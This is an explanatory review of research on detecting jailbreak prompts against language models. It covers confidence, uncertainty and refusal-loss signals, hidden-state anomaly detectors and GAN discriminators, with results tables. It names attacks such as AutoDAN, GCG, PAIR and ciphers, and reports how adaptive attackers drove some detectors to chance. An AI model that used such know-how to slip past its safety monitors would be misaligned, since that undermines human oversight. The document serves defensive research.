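Chen and colleagues' own detector uses the probabilities a model gives to each possible first token before it starts its answer. They call the highest probability the model's confidence, and flag a prompt when it falls below a threshold. They suggest that a jailbroken model still gives some probability to refusing, so the probability is split between words like "Sorry" and "Sure" and neither gets a very high share. They also suggest that jailbreaks differ from the model's training data, which makes the first token harder to predict.

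Two adjustments widen the gap between attacks and benign prompts. The first is to put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt. This tends to raise confidence on benign prompts more than on jailbreaks.

The other adjustment is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score z for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. With temperature τ, the confidence is

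e^(z₁/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₂/τ) + …),

where z₁ is the highest score. In the researchers' example, prompt A gives three tokens the scores 10, 9 and 1, while prompt B gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, A has a confidence of 0.73 and B has 0.79. At a temperature of 2, A has 0.62 and B has 0.58, so their order reverses. The temperature therefore affects which prompts the detector flags. Chen and colleagues chose it using a training set that included jailbreaks, so their detector is not purely an anomaly detector.

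The added instruction produced most of the improvement. On Vicuna 7B, confidence alone had an AUROC of only 0.16 against AutoDAN, because the model usually began its answers to these jailbreaks more confidently than its answers to benign prompts. The instruction raised the AUROC to 0.79, and temperature scaling then raised it to 0.80. Low confidence therefore does not always indicate a jailbreak, and a company would have to check whether it does on its own model.

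The method adds almost no time because the model has to compute these probabilities anyway. Llama 2 answered a set of benign prompts in 394 seconds without a detector, 396 seconds with this one, 412 seconds with a perplexity filter, and 1,568 seconds with a method that alters copies of each prompt and compares the resulting answers. But the instruction can change the answers ordinary users receive. On one benchmark, it raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred from 9.4% to 19.6%, while the score on another fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

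False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At the thresholds reported for AutoDAN, the detector caught 93% of attacks on Llama 2 7B but wrongly flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts. A version with a learned instruction raised the AUROC on Vicuna 7B from 0.80 to 0.997 for AutoDAN and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the cipher attack. Its training set included AutoDAN prompts but no cipher prompts, so the cipher result is better evidence that it generalises.

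Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both the detector and the model, and the AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48, or about chance. The AUROC stayed around 0.9 when the attacker designed prompts on a different model and then used them on Vicuna. The researchers suggest keeping the detection method secret, but that protection would disappear if the method leaked.

### Uncertainty over ten tokens

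*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl et al., 2026) measures uncertainty over the first ten tokens of the answer. Its system, SENTRY, uses a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers developed to detect false statements by language models.

TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. For each token, SENTRY removes it from its sentence and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original. The token's importance is

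rᵢ = 1 − |similarity of the two sentences|.

In "The murderer was the butler", removing "butler" changes the meaning more than removing "the", so "butler" has a higher importance. The system divides each importance by their total to get weights Rᵢ that add up to 1, and then calculates

TokenSAR = −[R₁ log p₁ + R₂ log p₂ + … + R₁₀ log p₁₀].

With equal weights, this score would be the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. A high score means the model gave low probabilities to the important words in its own answer.

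The researchers first tested eight open models on 50 benign prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for benign prompts (an average probability of about 86% per token), 0.12 for harmful requests and 0.44 for jailbreaks (about 64% per token). Harmful requests score low because the model refuses them with a standard phrase.

They then tested SENTRY on 600 prompts based on XSTest, a dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A third were benign, a third harmful and a third jailbreaks. For comparison, they ran a small version of LlamaGuard on the same ten-token answers. The table gives the F1 for detecting successful jailbreaks:

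| Model under attack | SENTRY | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.35 | 0.25 |

This comparison favours SENTRY, because LlamaGuard detects harmful content and ten tokens rarely contain much of it. In the first experiment, LlamaGuard did much better than SENTRY on Vicuna, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.45. Rubenbauer and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on models with weak safety training, such as Vicuna. The low score on Falcon3 is harder to interpret because the jailbreaks hardly worked on that model.

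SENTRY flags every prompt that scores above the 75th percentile of benign prompts, so by design it wrongly flags about a quarter of benign prompts. A company couldn't block that many users, but it could send the flagged prompts to a slower check. The true rate may be higher. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold set from 50 benign prompts was 0.21, but a larger collection of prompts that the researchers classed as benign had a typical score of 0.24, so the original threshold would probably flag about half of them.

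The test also can't show whether harmful intent causes the uncertainty. The jailbreaks for each model all used the same combination of techniques, and the researchers did not apply that combination to benign requests. The strange wording these techniques produce might make the start of any answer hard to predict.

### Small changes to the embedded prompt

A jailbreak often succeeds only narrowly, so a small change to the prompt can bring the refusal back. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector on this observation. They define a prompt's "refusal loss" as the probability that the model does not refuse it. To estimate it, the detector generates N answers, looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and calculates

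f = 1 − (number of refusals / N).

If f is below 0.5, the model refuses more often than not, and the detector rejects the prompt immediately.

Otherwise, the detector tests how sensitive f is to small changes. It doesn't edit any words. Instead, it adds the same small random list, μu, to the list of numbers that represents each token. It then generates N more answers and calculates f again. After doing this with P different random lists, it estimates the slope of f as

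g = [(f₁ − f)/μ] × u₁ + … + [(f_P − f)/μ] × u_P,

where f₁ to f_P are the new values. The detector flags the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold set on benign prompts.

In an invented example, a model refuses a jailbreak in 1 of 10 tries, so f = 0.9. After a small random change, it refuses in 6 of 10 tries, and f falls to 0.4. With μ = 0.02, the value used in the paper, this change contributes (−0.5/0.02)u₁ = −25u₁ to the slope. A benign prompt that gets no refusals before or after the change contributes zero.

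In *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, Chen (2026), who helped develop Gradient Cuff, illustrates the pattern with averages over 100 benign prompts and 100 GCG attacks on Vicuna. The model almost never refused the benign prompts, even after random changes. It answered most of the attacks when they were unchanged but refused many more as the changes grew.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 100 harmful requests, which they disguised with six kinds of attack, and on 100 benign prompts:

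| Detector | Llama 2 7B: TPR | Llama 2 7B: FPR | Vicuna 7B: TPR | Vicuna 7B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Refusal check and slope | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

Checking the slope helps most on Vicuna, which refuses fewer jailbreaks on its own than Llama 2 does. At a similar false positive rate, a perplexity filter caught 73.2% of attacks on Llama 2 and 40.1% on Vicuna. LlamaGuard, a supervised classifier, caught slightly more attacks than Gradient Cuff on Vicuna but fewer on Llama 2.

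The researchers also adapted three of the attacks to evade the detector. The true positive rate for PAIR on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, so the adapted attack got past the detector about twice as often. For the other five combinations of attack and model, the rate changed by about five percentage points or less.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With N = P = 10, the detector can need 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 answers to check one prompt, although generating ten times as many answers in parallel took only 1.3 times as long. Like detectors that read hidden states, the method also needs access to the model's internals.

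Chen's later comparison favours Token Highlighter, a less computationally intensive method that he also helped develop. It estimates which tokens do most to make the model agree to a request, then weakens their representations. This makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and the method does not need to check whether the prompt is an attack first.

### Which attacks each signal catches

| Signal | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it is likely to miss |
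|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | Optimised gibberish, disguised spelling, simple letter codes | Fluent role play, persuasion, predictable templates |
| Low confidence in the first token | Many fluent templates and ciphers, especially on Llama 2 | Attacks optimised against both the detector and the model |
| High uncertainty over ten tokens | Attacks that leave the important words of the answer hard to predict | Attacks with a predictable opening, and attacks on models with weak safety training |
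| Steep refusal loss | Attacks that only narrowly avoid a refusal | Attacks that still work after small changes |

A bookshop customer's plea for the ending on behalf of a dying aunt would pass a perplexity filter because it is fluent English. The other three signals might catch the plea if it barely overcomes the model's training to refuse, but this is a guess, since none of these studies reports results for emotional coercion separately.

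Attacks that keep changing form are especially hard to detect by perplexity. An attacker can take the same request from high perplexity to low by switching from a letter code to a fluent template. The other signals depend on how the model responds, so rewording alone may affect them less. But their scores also varied widely between models. Most of the tests used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

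## Can the model's internal activity reveal an attack?

Perplexity depends on a prompt's wording, so an attacker can lower it by writing more fluently. Some researchers have therefore built detectors that use hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The best of these detectors give similar scores for very different kinds of jailbreak, and two of them need no jailbreaks for training, though both need examples of plainly harmful requests. Both also miss many more attacks when the designer allows very few false alarms.

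### Why hidden states may show what the wording hides

A model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's model in Morse code how the novel ends. Once the model decodes the question, its hidden states may resemble those for the same question in plain English. A detector that reads these states can therefore use the model's interpretation of the prompt.

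Role-play attacks, by contrast, may leave the request in plain English but surround it with a story. Zhang and colleagues point out that a jailbreak usually combines a harmful request with text that gets the model to answer it. They suggest that the request influences the hidden states more in some layers, and the surrounding text does in others. In their tests of AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreaks, the hidden states looked most like those of harmful requests at around layers 16 to 20. After about layer 22, they became more like those of benign prompts.

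Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for such differences in eight open models. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with one dimension for the prompts, one for the tokens and one for the numbers that represent each token. They then approximated every entry in the array as a sum of R simple patterns:

xᵢⱼₖ ≈ a₁ᵢ × b₁ⱼ × c₁ₖ + … + a_Rᵢ × b_Rⱼ × c_Rₖ.

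Here a₁ᵢ measures how strongly prompt i shows the first pattern, and b and c describe where the pattern occurs among the tokens and numbers. When the researchers plotted prompts by their a values, jailbreaks and benign prompts formed clearly separate clusters. They trained a classifier on the same values, using labelled examples, so their detector is supervised.

In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, skipping the layers where jailbreaks stood out most blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved the model's behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. This suggests that these layers help jailbreaks work, although skipping them might also make the model worse at following any complicated instructions.

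The clusters don't prove that the model recognises harmful intent. Jailbreaks are often long and full of instructions, so some of the difference may come from their style. The researchers also saw similar patterns across models, and three of the eight were base models, which have no training in refusal.

### Distance from the average prompt

A simple anomaly score is the distance between a prompt's hidden state and the average for benign prompts. But plain distance treats every direction alike, even though some combinations of numbers are much more common than others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

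D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where h is the hidden state and μ is the benign average. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix.

Two measurements are enough to show the effect. Suppose that the bookshop records each book's page count and weight, both in standard deviations above or below average. Longer books tend to be heavier, with a correlation of 0.8. For a book with page count x and weight y, the formula becomes

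D = √[(x² − 2 × 0.8 × x × y + y²) / (1 − 0.8²)].

An unusually long but unusually light book, with x = 2 and y = −2, has a Mahalanobis distance of √(14.4/0.36) ≈ 6.3. An equally long and unusually heavy book, with x = 2 and y = 2, has a distance of √(1.6/0.36) ≈ 2.1. The plain distance is √8 ≈ 2.8 for both. The light book has the larger Mahalanobis distance because long books are rarely light.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, each hidden state typically contains 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the designer has fewer than 4,096 prompts, the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. To avoid this, designers usually compress the hidden states first, add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, or do both.

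Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, do both. They also measure the distance to the average for plainly harmful requests, and calculate

score = D²(benign) − D²(harmful).

A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of benign prompts. They moved towards the harmful region only as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 7B.

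TrajGuard therefore checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it averages the scores from eight layers over the last eight tokens and smooths the result. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks the model itself whether the exchange is harmful. Across 12 attacks and four open models, TrajGuard prevented 95% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. The method takes about 5 milliseconds per token.

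The low FPR comes from the whole system, including the model's own check, so it does not measure how well the distances work alone. Liu and colleagues also used hidden states from jailbreaks to choose the eight layers, so their method needs examples of attacks even though it needs no training in the usual sense.

Including harmful requests in the score addresses a basic weakness of anomaly detectors, which can flag harmless prompts just because they are unfamiliar. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that many lightweight detectors have this problem. They found that detectors built only on benign inputs tend to confuse new benign inputs with malicious ones. Their own detectors compare a prompt with both benign and malicious examples, using either Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours.

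The overlap that Liu and colleagues found also suggests a limit for detectors that read only the prompt. They summarized each group of prompts by its average and spread, so how serious the limit is depends on the score used. Detectors that compare patterns across many layers can separate many jailbreaks from benign prompts before the model writes anything.

### Rebuilding a safe pattern

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Learning to Detect, a detector that protects models that read images as well as text. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. An autoencoder trained only on safe inputs should rebuild similar inputs well and unusual ones badly.

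The autoencoder works on a short list of probabilities for each prompt, s₁ to sₘ, rather than directly on hidden states. To get these probabilities, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each layer, which reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe. They used 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful prompts, each with a matching image. They kept only the layers where the classifier was right on at least 90% of validation prompts, so the list has one probability for each of those layers.

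They then trained the autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe prompts. If ŝ₁ to ŝₘ are the rebuilt probabilities, the reconstruction error is

δ = (ŝ₁ − s₁)² + … + (ŝₘ − sₘ)².

In an invented example with three layers, a safe prompt has the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The autoencoder rebuilds these as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total squared error of 0.01. A jailbreak has the probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, which the autoencoder rebuilds as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, for an error of 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.30.

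To choose the threshold, Liang and colleagues ran about 100 more safe prompts through the detector and took the 90th percentile of their errors. For the model LLaVA, this was 0.253, so the jailbreak in the example would raise an alarm. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks, but the detector will wrongly flag roughly 10% of similar safe prompts. Because the threshold is based on only about 100 prompts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

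The researchers tested the detector on six kinds of attack, none of which it had encountered in training:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.982 | 0.965 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.984 | 0.925 | 76% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.880 | 72% |

On every model, the detector had its lowest AUROC on MML, an attack that disguises a request across an image and its accompanying text. At the normal threshold, its F1 on this attack was still 0.91 to 0.96. With a threshold strict enough for an FPR of 1%, it caught no MML attacks on any model, because a few benign prompts had higher errors than the attacks. One benign prompt with a higher error than an MML attack was a request for Python code to draw a figure like the one in the image.

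Liang and colleagues also checked benign prompts unlike those in the training data, using art, computer science and mathematics questions from a university-level test. On LLaVA, the average errors for these subjects were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary safe test prompts and 0.48 to 0.90 for the six attacks. Results on the other two models followed the same pattern, so this detector does not seem to treat every difficult or unfamiliar question as an attack.

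Averages can hide false alarms, though, and the researchers do not report how many of these questions crossed the threshold. For mathematics, the threshold was only about 1.7 to 2.4 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model, so a few questions may well have crossed it. Exam questions also rarely contain words associated with harm, so they are a fairly easy test for false alarms.

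The system depends heavily on its layer classifiers. In experiments that removed or replaced parts of the system, AUROC fell most when the researchers gave the autoencoder raw hidden states instead of the classifiers' probabilities. Replacing the autoencoder with a simple threshold on each layer's probability lowered AUROC less, to an average of between 0.86 and 0.88. Anomaly detection helped, but mainly after the supervised classifiers had picked out the information about safety.

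### Following a prompt through the layers

Zhang and colleagues published Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) in June 2026. The method identifies which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer, without training classifiers. The "manifold" is the curved surface on which hidden states are thought to lie, which has far fewer dimensions than there are numbers describing each state. The "trajectory" is the prompt's path from one layer to the next.

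The detector begins with a reference bank of 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests. The benign prompts include 200 pseudo-malicious ones, which are harmless questions with alarming words. The bank contains no jailbreaks. The researchers run every prompt through the model and store the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer.

When a new prompt arrives, the detector ranks all 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their plain distance from it, nearest first. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, the average is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5. If all 800 harmful prompts are nearer, the benign prompts rank 801 to 810, and the average is 805.5.

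Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so each prompt becomes a list of 32 average ranks. A question about the bookshop's opening hours should have low ranks throughout. A jailbreak's ranks tend to rise at some layers and fall at others, because the jailbreak resembles harmful requests in one part of the model and benign prompts in another. Ranks are also easier to compare across layers than plain distances, which may be much larger in one layer than in the next.

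The last step is an isolation forest, a common anomaly detector made of random decision trees. Unlike the random forests that classify known jailbreaks, it uses no labels. MTK fits 500 trees to the lists of ranks from benign prompts, using a sample of up to 512 lists for each tree. Each tree picks a layer and a cut-off at random, divides the lists into those above and below the cut-off, then keeps dividing each group in the same way. An unusual list tends to be separated from the rest in fewer cuts than a typical one.

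The standard score for an isolation forest is

s = 2^(−L/c),

where L is the average number of cuts a prompt goes through and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. For 512 lists, c is about 11.6. A prompt that needs 11.6 cuts gets a score of 0.5, and one that needs only 6 gets 0.70. To accept false alarms on 5% of benign prompts, the designer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores.

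Zhang and colleagues compared MTK with seven other detectors, using ten attacks on four models. The table includes three of the other detectors. SelfDefend asks a separate language model to judge the prompt, HiddenDetect compares hidden states with a direction associated with refusal, and Gradient Cuff measures how small changes affect refusal:

| Model | MTK: mean AUROC | MTK: lowest AUROC | SelfDefend: mean | HiddenDetect: mean | Gradient Cuff: mean |
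|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.848 | 0.776 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.584 | 0.432 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 0.789 | 0.600 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.668 |

MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model, and the second highest in six. Its consistency is more impressive than its average. On Llama 2, its AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 for attacks as different as optimised gibberish, readable role play and requests in Zulu. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of a perplexity filter ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. A detector with steadier scores should cope better with an attacker who switches between forms, although Zhang and colleagues tested each attack separately.

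One of the ten attacks, PAP, rewrites harmful requests as persuasive appeals. MTK's AUROC on it was between 0.89 and 0.94. PAP is the closest of the ten to emotional coercion, but it mixes emotional appeals with many other kinds of persuasion, so the result may not apply to attacks that rely on emotion alone.

The detectors catch fewer attacks when false alarms have to be rare. Against GCG attacks, MTK caught 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 83%, 52% and 3% at the same rates. MTK also held up better than four earlier detectors against attackers who knew how it worked.

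The size of MTK's lead over the other detectors is uncertain. In the main comparison, Gradient Cuff had an AUROC of 0.57 for GCG attacks on Llama 2. In another experiment in the same paper, it caught 90% of GCG attacks at an FPR of 5%, which would mean an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The two experiments used different benign prompts, which may explain the gap. If so, the ranking of detectors depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts.

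MTK's own scores may also be slightly too high. The researchers compared several designs using three of the ten attacks on Llama 2:

| Design choice | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default: 800 prompts of each kind, isolation forest | 0.938 |
| 200 prompts of each kind | 0.838 |
| 1,600 prompts of each kind | 0.906 |
| One-class support vector machine instead of an isolation forest | 0.878 |
| Principal component analysis instead of an isolation forest | 0.814 |

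The default was the best design in each comparison. If Zhang and colleagues chose it for that reason, they used jailbreaks to tune the detector, though not to train it. Its AUROC on completely new attacks would then probably be a little lower.

Some jailbreaks in the test may contain requests that were already in the bank, because about a third of the bank's harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection that also supplied the requests behind the jailbreaks. This overlap probably explains little of the result, because a bank whose harmful requests came only from another collection, SafeRLHF, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93. That range comes from the choice of benign prompts, so a company would need to choose them carefully.

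### Learning from altered prompts or from real attacks

Two other detectors address the shortage of attack examples in different ways. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial examples from benign pairs of images and text, while *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) collects a large number of real ones.

SelfGuard uses CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, rather than reading the hidden states of the model it protects. Jing and colleagues alter benign image-text pairs by breaking the match between image and text (for instance, by attaching the text to a different picture), inserting a harmful concept into both, or adding misleading instructions. The detector learns one score for each kind of change and adds the scores together using learned weights. The score for harmful concepts is again a reconstruction error, based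 on how strongly the input matches each entry in a list of forbidden subjects.

In tests on three public collections of attacks, SelfGuard had AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.982 after training on a few hundred benign pairs. Training it on a different collection of benign pairs lowered the AUROC on one of these tests from 0.977 to 0.940. Unusual benign prompts were a bigger problem. On a set of long, heavily formatted or complicated questions, the detector caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless prompts. The five other detectors in this test wrongly flagged 27% to 40%.

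Jing and colleagues choose the threshold on a validation set. They report that raising it from 0.45 to 0.50 reduced the share of attacks caught from 92% to 69%, and that 0.45 gave the best F1. Calculating F1 requires attacks as well as benign prompts, so a company that chose its threshold this way would need some real attacks, even though SelfGuard can train without them.

SALLIE, a supervised detector from Azov and colleagues, stores the hidden states of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. The malicious examples include jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images. For a new prompt, the detector finds the k most similar examples at each layer and calculates the share that are malicious. It averages these shares over a range of layers. If three of the five most similar examples are malicious at one layer and four of five at another, the average for those two layers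 is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

The researchers chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts. On new test data, the results were quite different from that target:

| Model | Text: FPR | Text: TPR on jailbreaks | Images: FPR | Images: TPR on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 0.5% | 61% | 11% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
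| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The false positive rate for images on Phi-3.5 was more than 100 times the limit the researchers had set, and further tuning did not solve the problem. With settings chosen jointly for Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3, and only the threshold adjusted for Phi-3.5, the detector had no false alarms on images and a higher F1 than the fully tuned version (0.99 against 0.96). Performance also varied by source. SALLIE missed all 140 image injections from one collection on Gemma 3 but caught them all on Phi-3.5.

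The detectors need quite different kinds of data:

| Detector | Training or reference data | How designers choose the threshold | Does it need jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajGuard | Benign and plainly harmful requests | Separately for each model | Yes, to choose the layers |
| Learning to Detect | Safe and plainly harmful prompts | 90th percentile of scores on safe prompts | No |
| MTK | Benign and plainly harmful prompts | Chosen percentile of scores on benign prompts | No, although the researchers may have used some for tuning |
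| SelfGuard | Benign pairs, altered copies and a list of harmful concepts | On a validation set | Not for training, but choosing the threshold by F1 requires attacks |
| SALLIE | Benign prompts, jailbreaks and injections | Fewest misses with a validation FPR of at most 0.1% | Yes |

Only Learning to Detect and MTK can be trained and have a threshold set without jailbreaks. Both still use plainly harmful requests, so neither is a pure anomaly detector. This is a small drawback in practice, because public collections of such requests already exist and do not go out of date when attackers invent a new disguise. When Liang and colleagues replaced their harmful training prompts with another public collection, AUROC stayed almost the same on two models and rose on the third.

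### Access to the model, and its age

Most of these detectors read the model's hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use them. SelfGuard is the exception because it uses CLIP instead. Azov and colleagues suggest that customers without access could run a small open model in front of the main one and read the small model's hidden states, but they have not tested this. The small model might fail to decode a disguised request, such as one in Morse code, that the larger model can decode.

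A detector also has to be refitted for each new model, because the numbers in the hidden states have different meanings. Refitting can be quick. Liang and colleagues trained their classifiers and autoencoder in 14 seconds, once they had the hidden states. Azov and colleagues tested their settings on Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from 2026 that they had not used to choose those settings. They built a new set of stored examples and adjusted only the threshold. This increased F1 from 0.68 to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text.

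Most of the other evidence comes from older models. Zhang and colleagues' main tests used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of which date from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same idea to a much stronger system by training a classifier on Claude's hidden states. But that classifier learned from labelled examples, so its success is weak evidence that anomaly detectors such as MTK would work on such systems.

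It is hard to predict how an anomaly detector would perform on the strongest models of 2026. A more capable model may represent the purpose of a prompt more clearly, which would make attacks easier to detect. But many newer models reason at length before they answer. Such a model may not yet represent the meaning of a disguised request at the last token of the prompt, where Learning to Detect, MTK and SALLIE all measure internal activity.

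## What does a GAN discriminator learn?

Even MTK and Learning to Detect need plainly harmful requests for comparison, whereas a GAN generates its own examples. But if training works exactly as intended, the discriminator stops being useful as a detector. Researchers have found workarounds that perform fairly well on images, but there is much less evidence that they work on text.

### A game between two networks

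Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example G(z). The discriminator D takes any example x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real.

Both networks train on the same quantity:

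V = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated examples.

Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. If D gives every real example 0.9 and every generated example 0.1, V is log 0.9 + log 0.9 ≈ −0.21. If G improves until D gives every example 0.5, V falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −1.39.

The two networks take turns:

1. Draw a batch of real examples and generate a batch of artificial ones.
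2. Adjust D slightly to raise V.
3. Generate a new batch and adjust G slightly to lower V.

Early in training, the generated examples are so poor that D rejects them with confidence, and small changes to G barely affect V. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. When D gives a generated example a score of 0.01, the new objective makes the training signal 99 times as strong.

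To use a GAN as an anomaly detector, a designer would train it with benign prompts as the real examples, then flag any prompt that the discriminator scores low.

### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out which discriminator is best against a given generator. Let p_data(x) be the density of real examples at x, which is roughly how common examples like x are. Let p_gen(x) be the density of generated examples. The contribution of x to V is

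p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_gen(x) × log(1 − D(x)).

This is largest when p_data(x)/D(x) = p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

Here are some invented densities for prompts to the bookshop's model:

| Prompt | Benign density | Generator's density | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common question, early in training | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| The same question, later in training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
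| The same question, once the generator matches the benign prompts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Rare harmless question | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 |
| New kind of attack | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The score depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it doesn't measure how common a prompt is. The rare question scores 0.91, while the common one scores 0.67 later in training.

The case in the third row is a serious problem for detection. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator ends up matching the real data exactly. The best discriminator then returns 0.5 for every example, so no threshold can separate one example from another. Real training doesn't satisfy those conditions. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proofs depend on convexity, a mathematical property the game lacks when the generator and discriminator are deep neural networks.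 *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual training methods as practical techniques that don't solve the game exactly. A real discriminator may therefore keep some ability to detect anomalies, but the theory doesn't establish how much.

The last row is a separate problem because the proof leaves D undefined where neither distribution has any examples, since no value there would change V. A real network still returns a score for such a prompt, but nothing in training pushes that score down. If neither the benign data nor the generator's output contains Morse code, the discriminator might give a request in Morse code 0.01 or 0.99.

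### Stopping before the generator succeeds

One remedy is to stop training while the discriminator can still tell real examples from generated ones. *Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts from the simpler idea of scattering artificial examples at random and training a classifier to separate them from the real data. This fails when each example consists of many numbers, because there are too many combinations to cover. Dividing each of 20 numbers into two ranges gives more than a million combinations, and hidden states contain far more than 20 numbers.

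Their method, SO-GAAL, uses a generator to put the artificial examples where they are most informative. Early in training, these examples are far from the real data, and the discriminator draws only a rough boundary. As they move closer, the boundary tightens. But training has to stop at the right time, which Liu and colleagues say is extremely difficult to judge without prior information about the data.

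Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, saved many versions of the discriminator during training and kept the one that best separated normal images from a set of real outliers. They did not train the discriminator on these outliers. They found that neither the final version nor the one with the lowest training error worked.

They tested this with images of 200 kinds of object as the normal data and four other image collections, including handwritten digits and street scenes, as outliers. They used one outlier collection to choose the discriminator and tested it on the others. When the GAN worked on features (the numbers by which an existing image classifier represents an image), the discriminator's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.999. A supervised classifier trained on the same outliers and features scored between 0.70 and 0.98. This suggests that a few known attacks could help a designer choose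 a discriminator that also detects other kinds of attack.

A handwritten digit looks nothing like a typical photograph, though, so this was a fairly easy test. Kong and Ramanan also looked for unfamiliar objects, such as pushchairs, in ordinary street scenes, which is closer to finding a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking story. When they used real outliers only to choose the discriminator, the GAN scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.72 of a simple confidence score. Adding real outliers to the training data raised the GAN's score to 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the supervised classifier. Most of the improvement on this harder task came from labelled examples.

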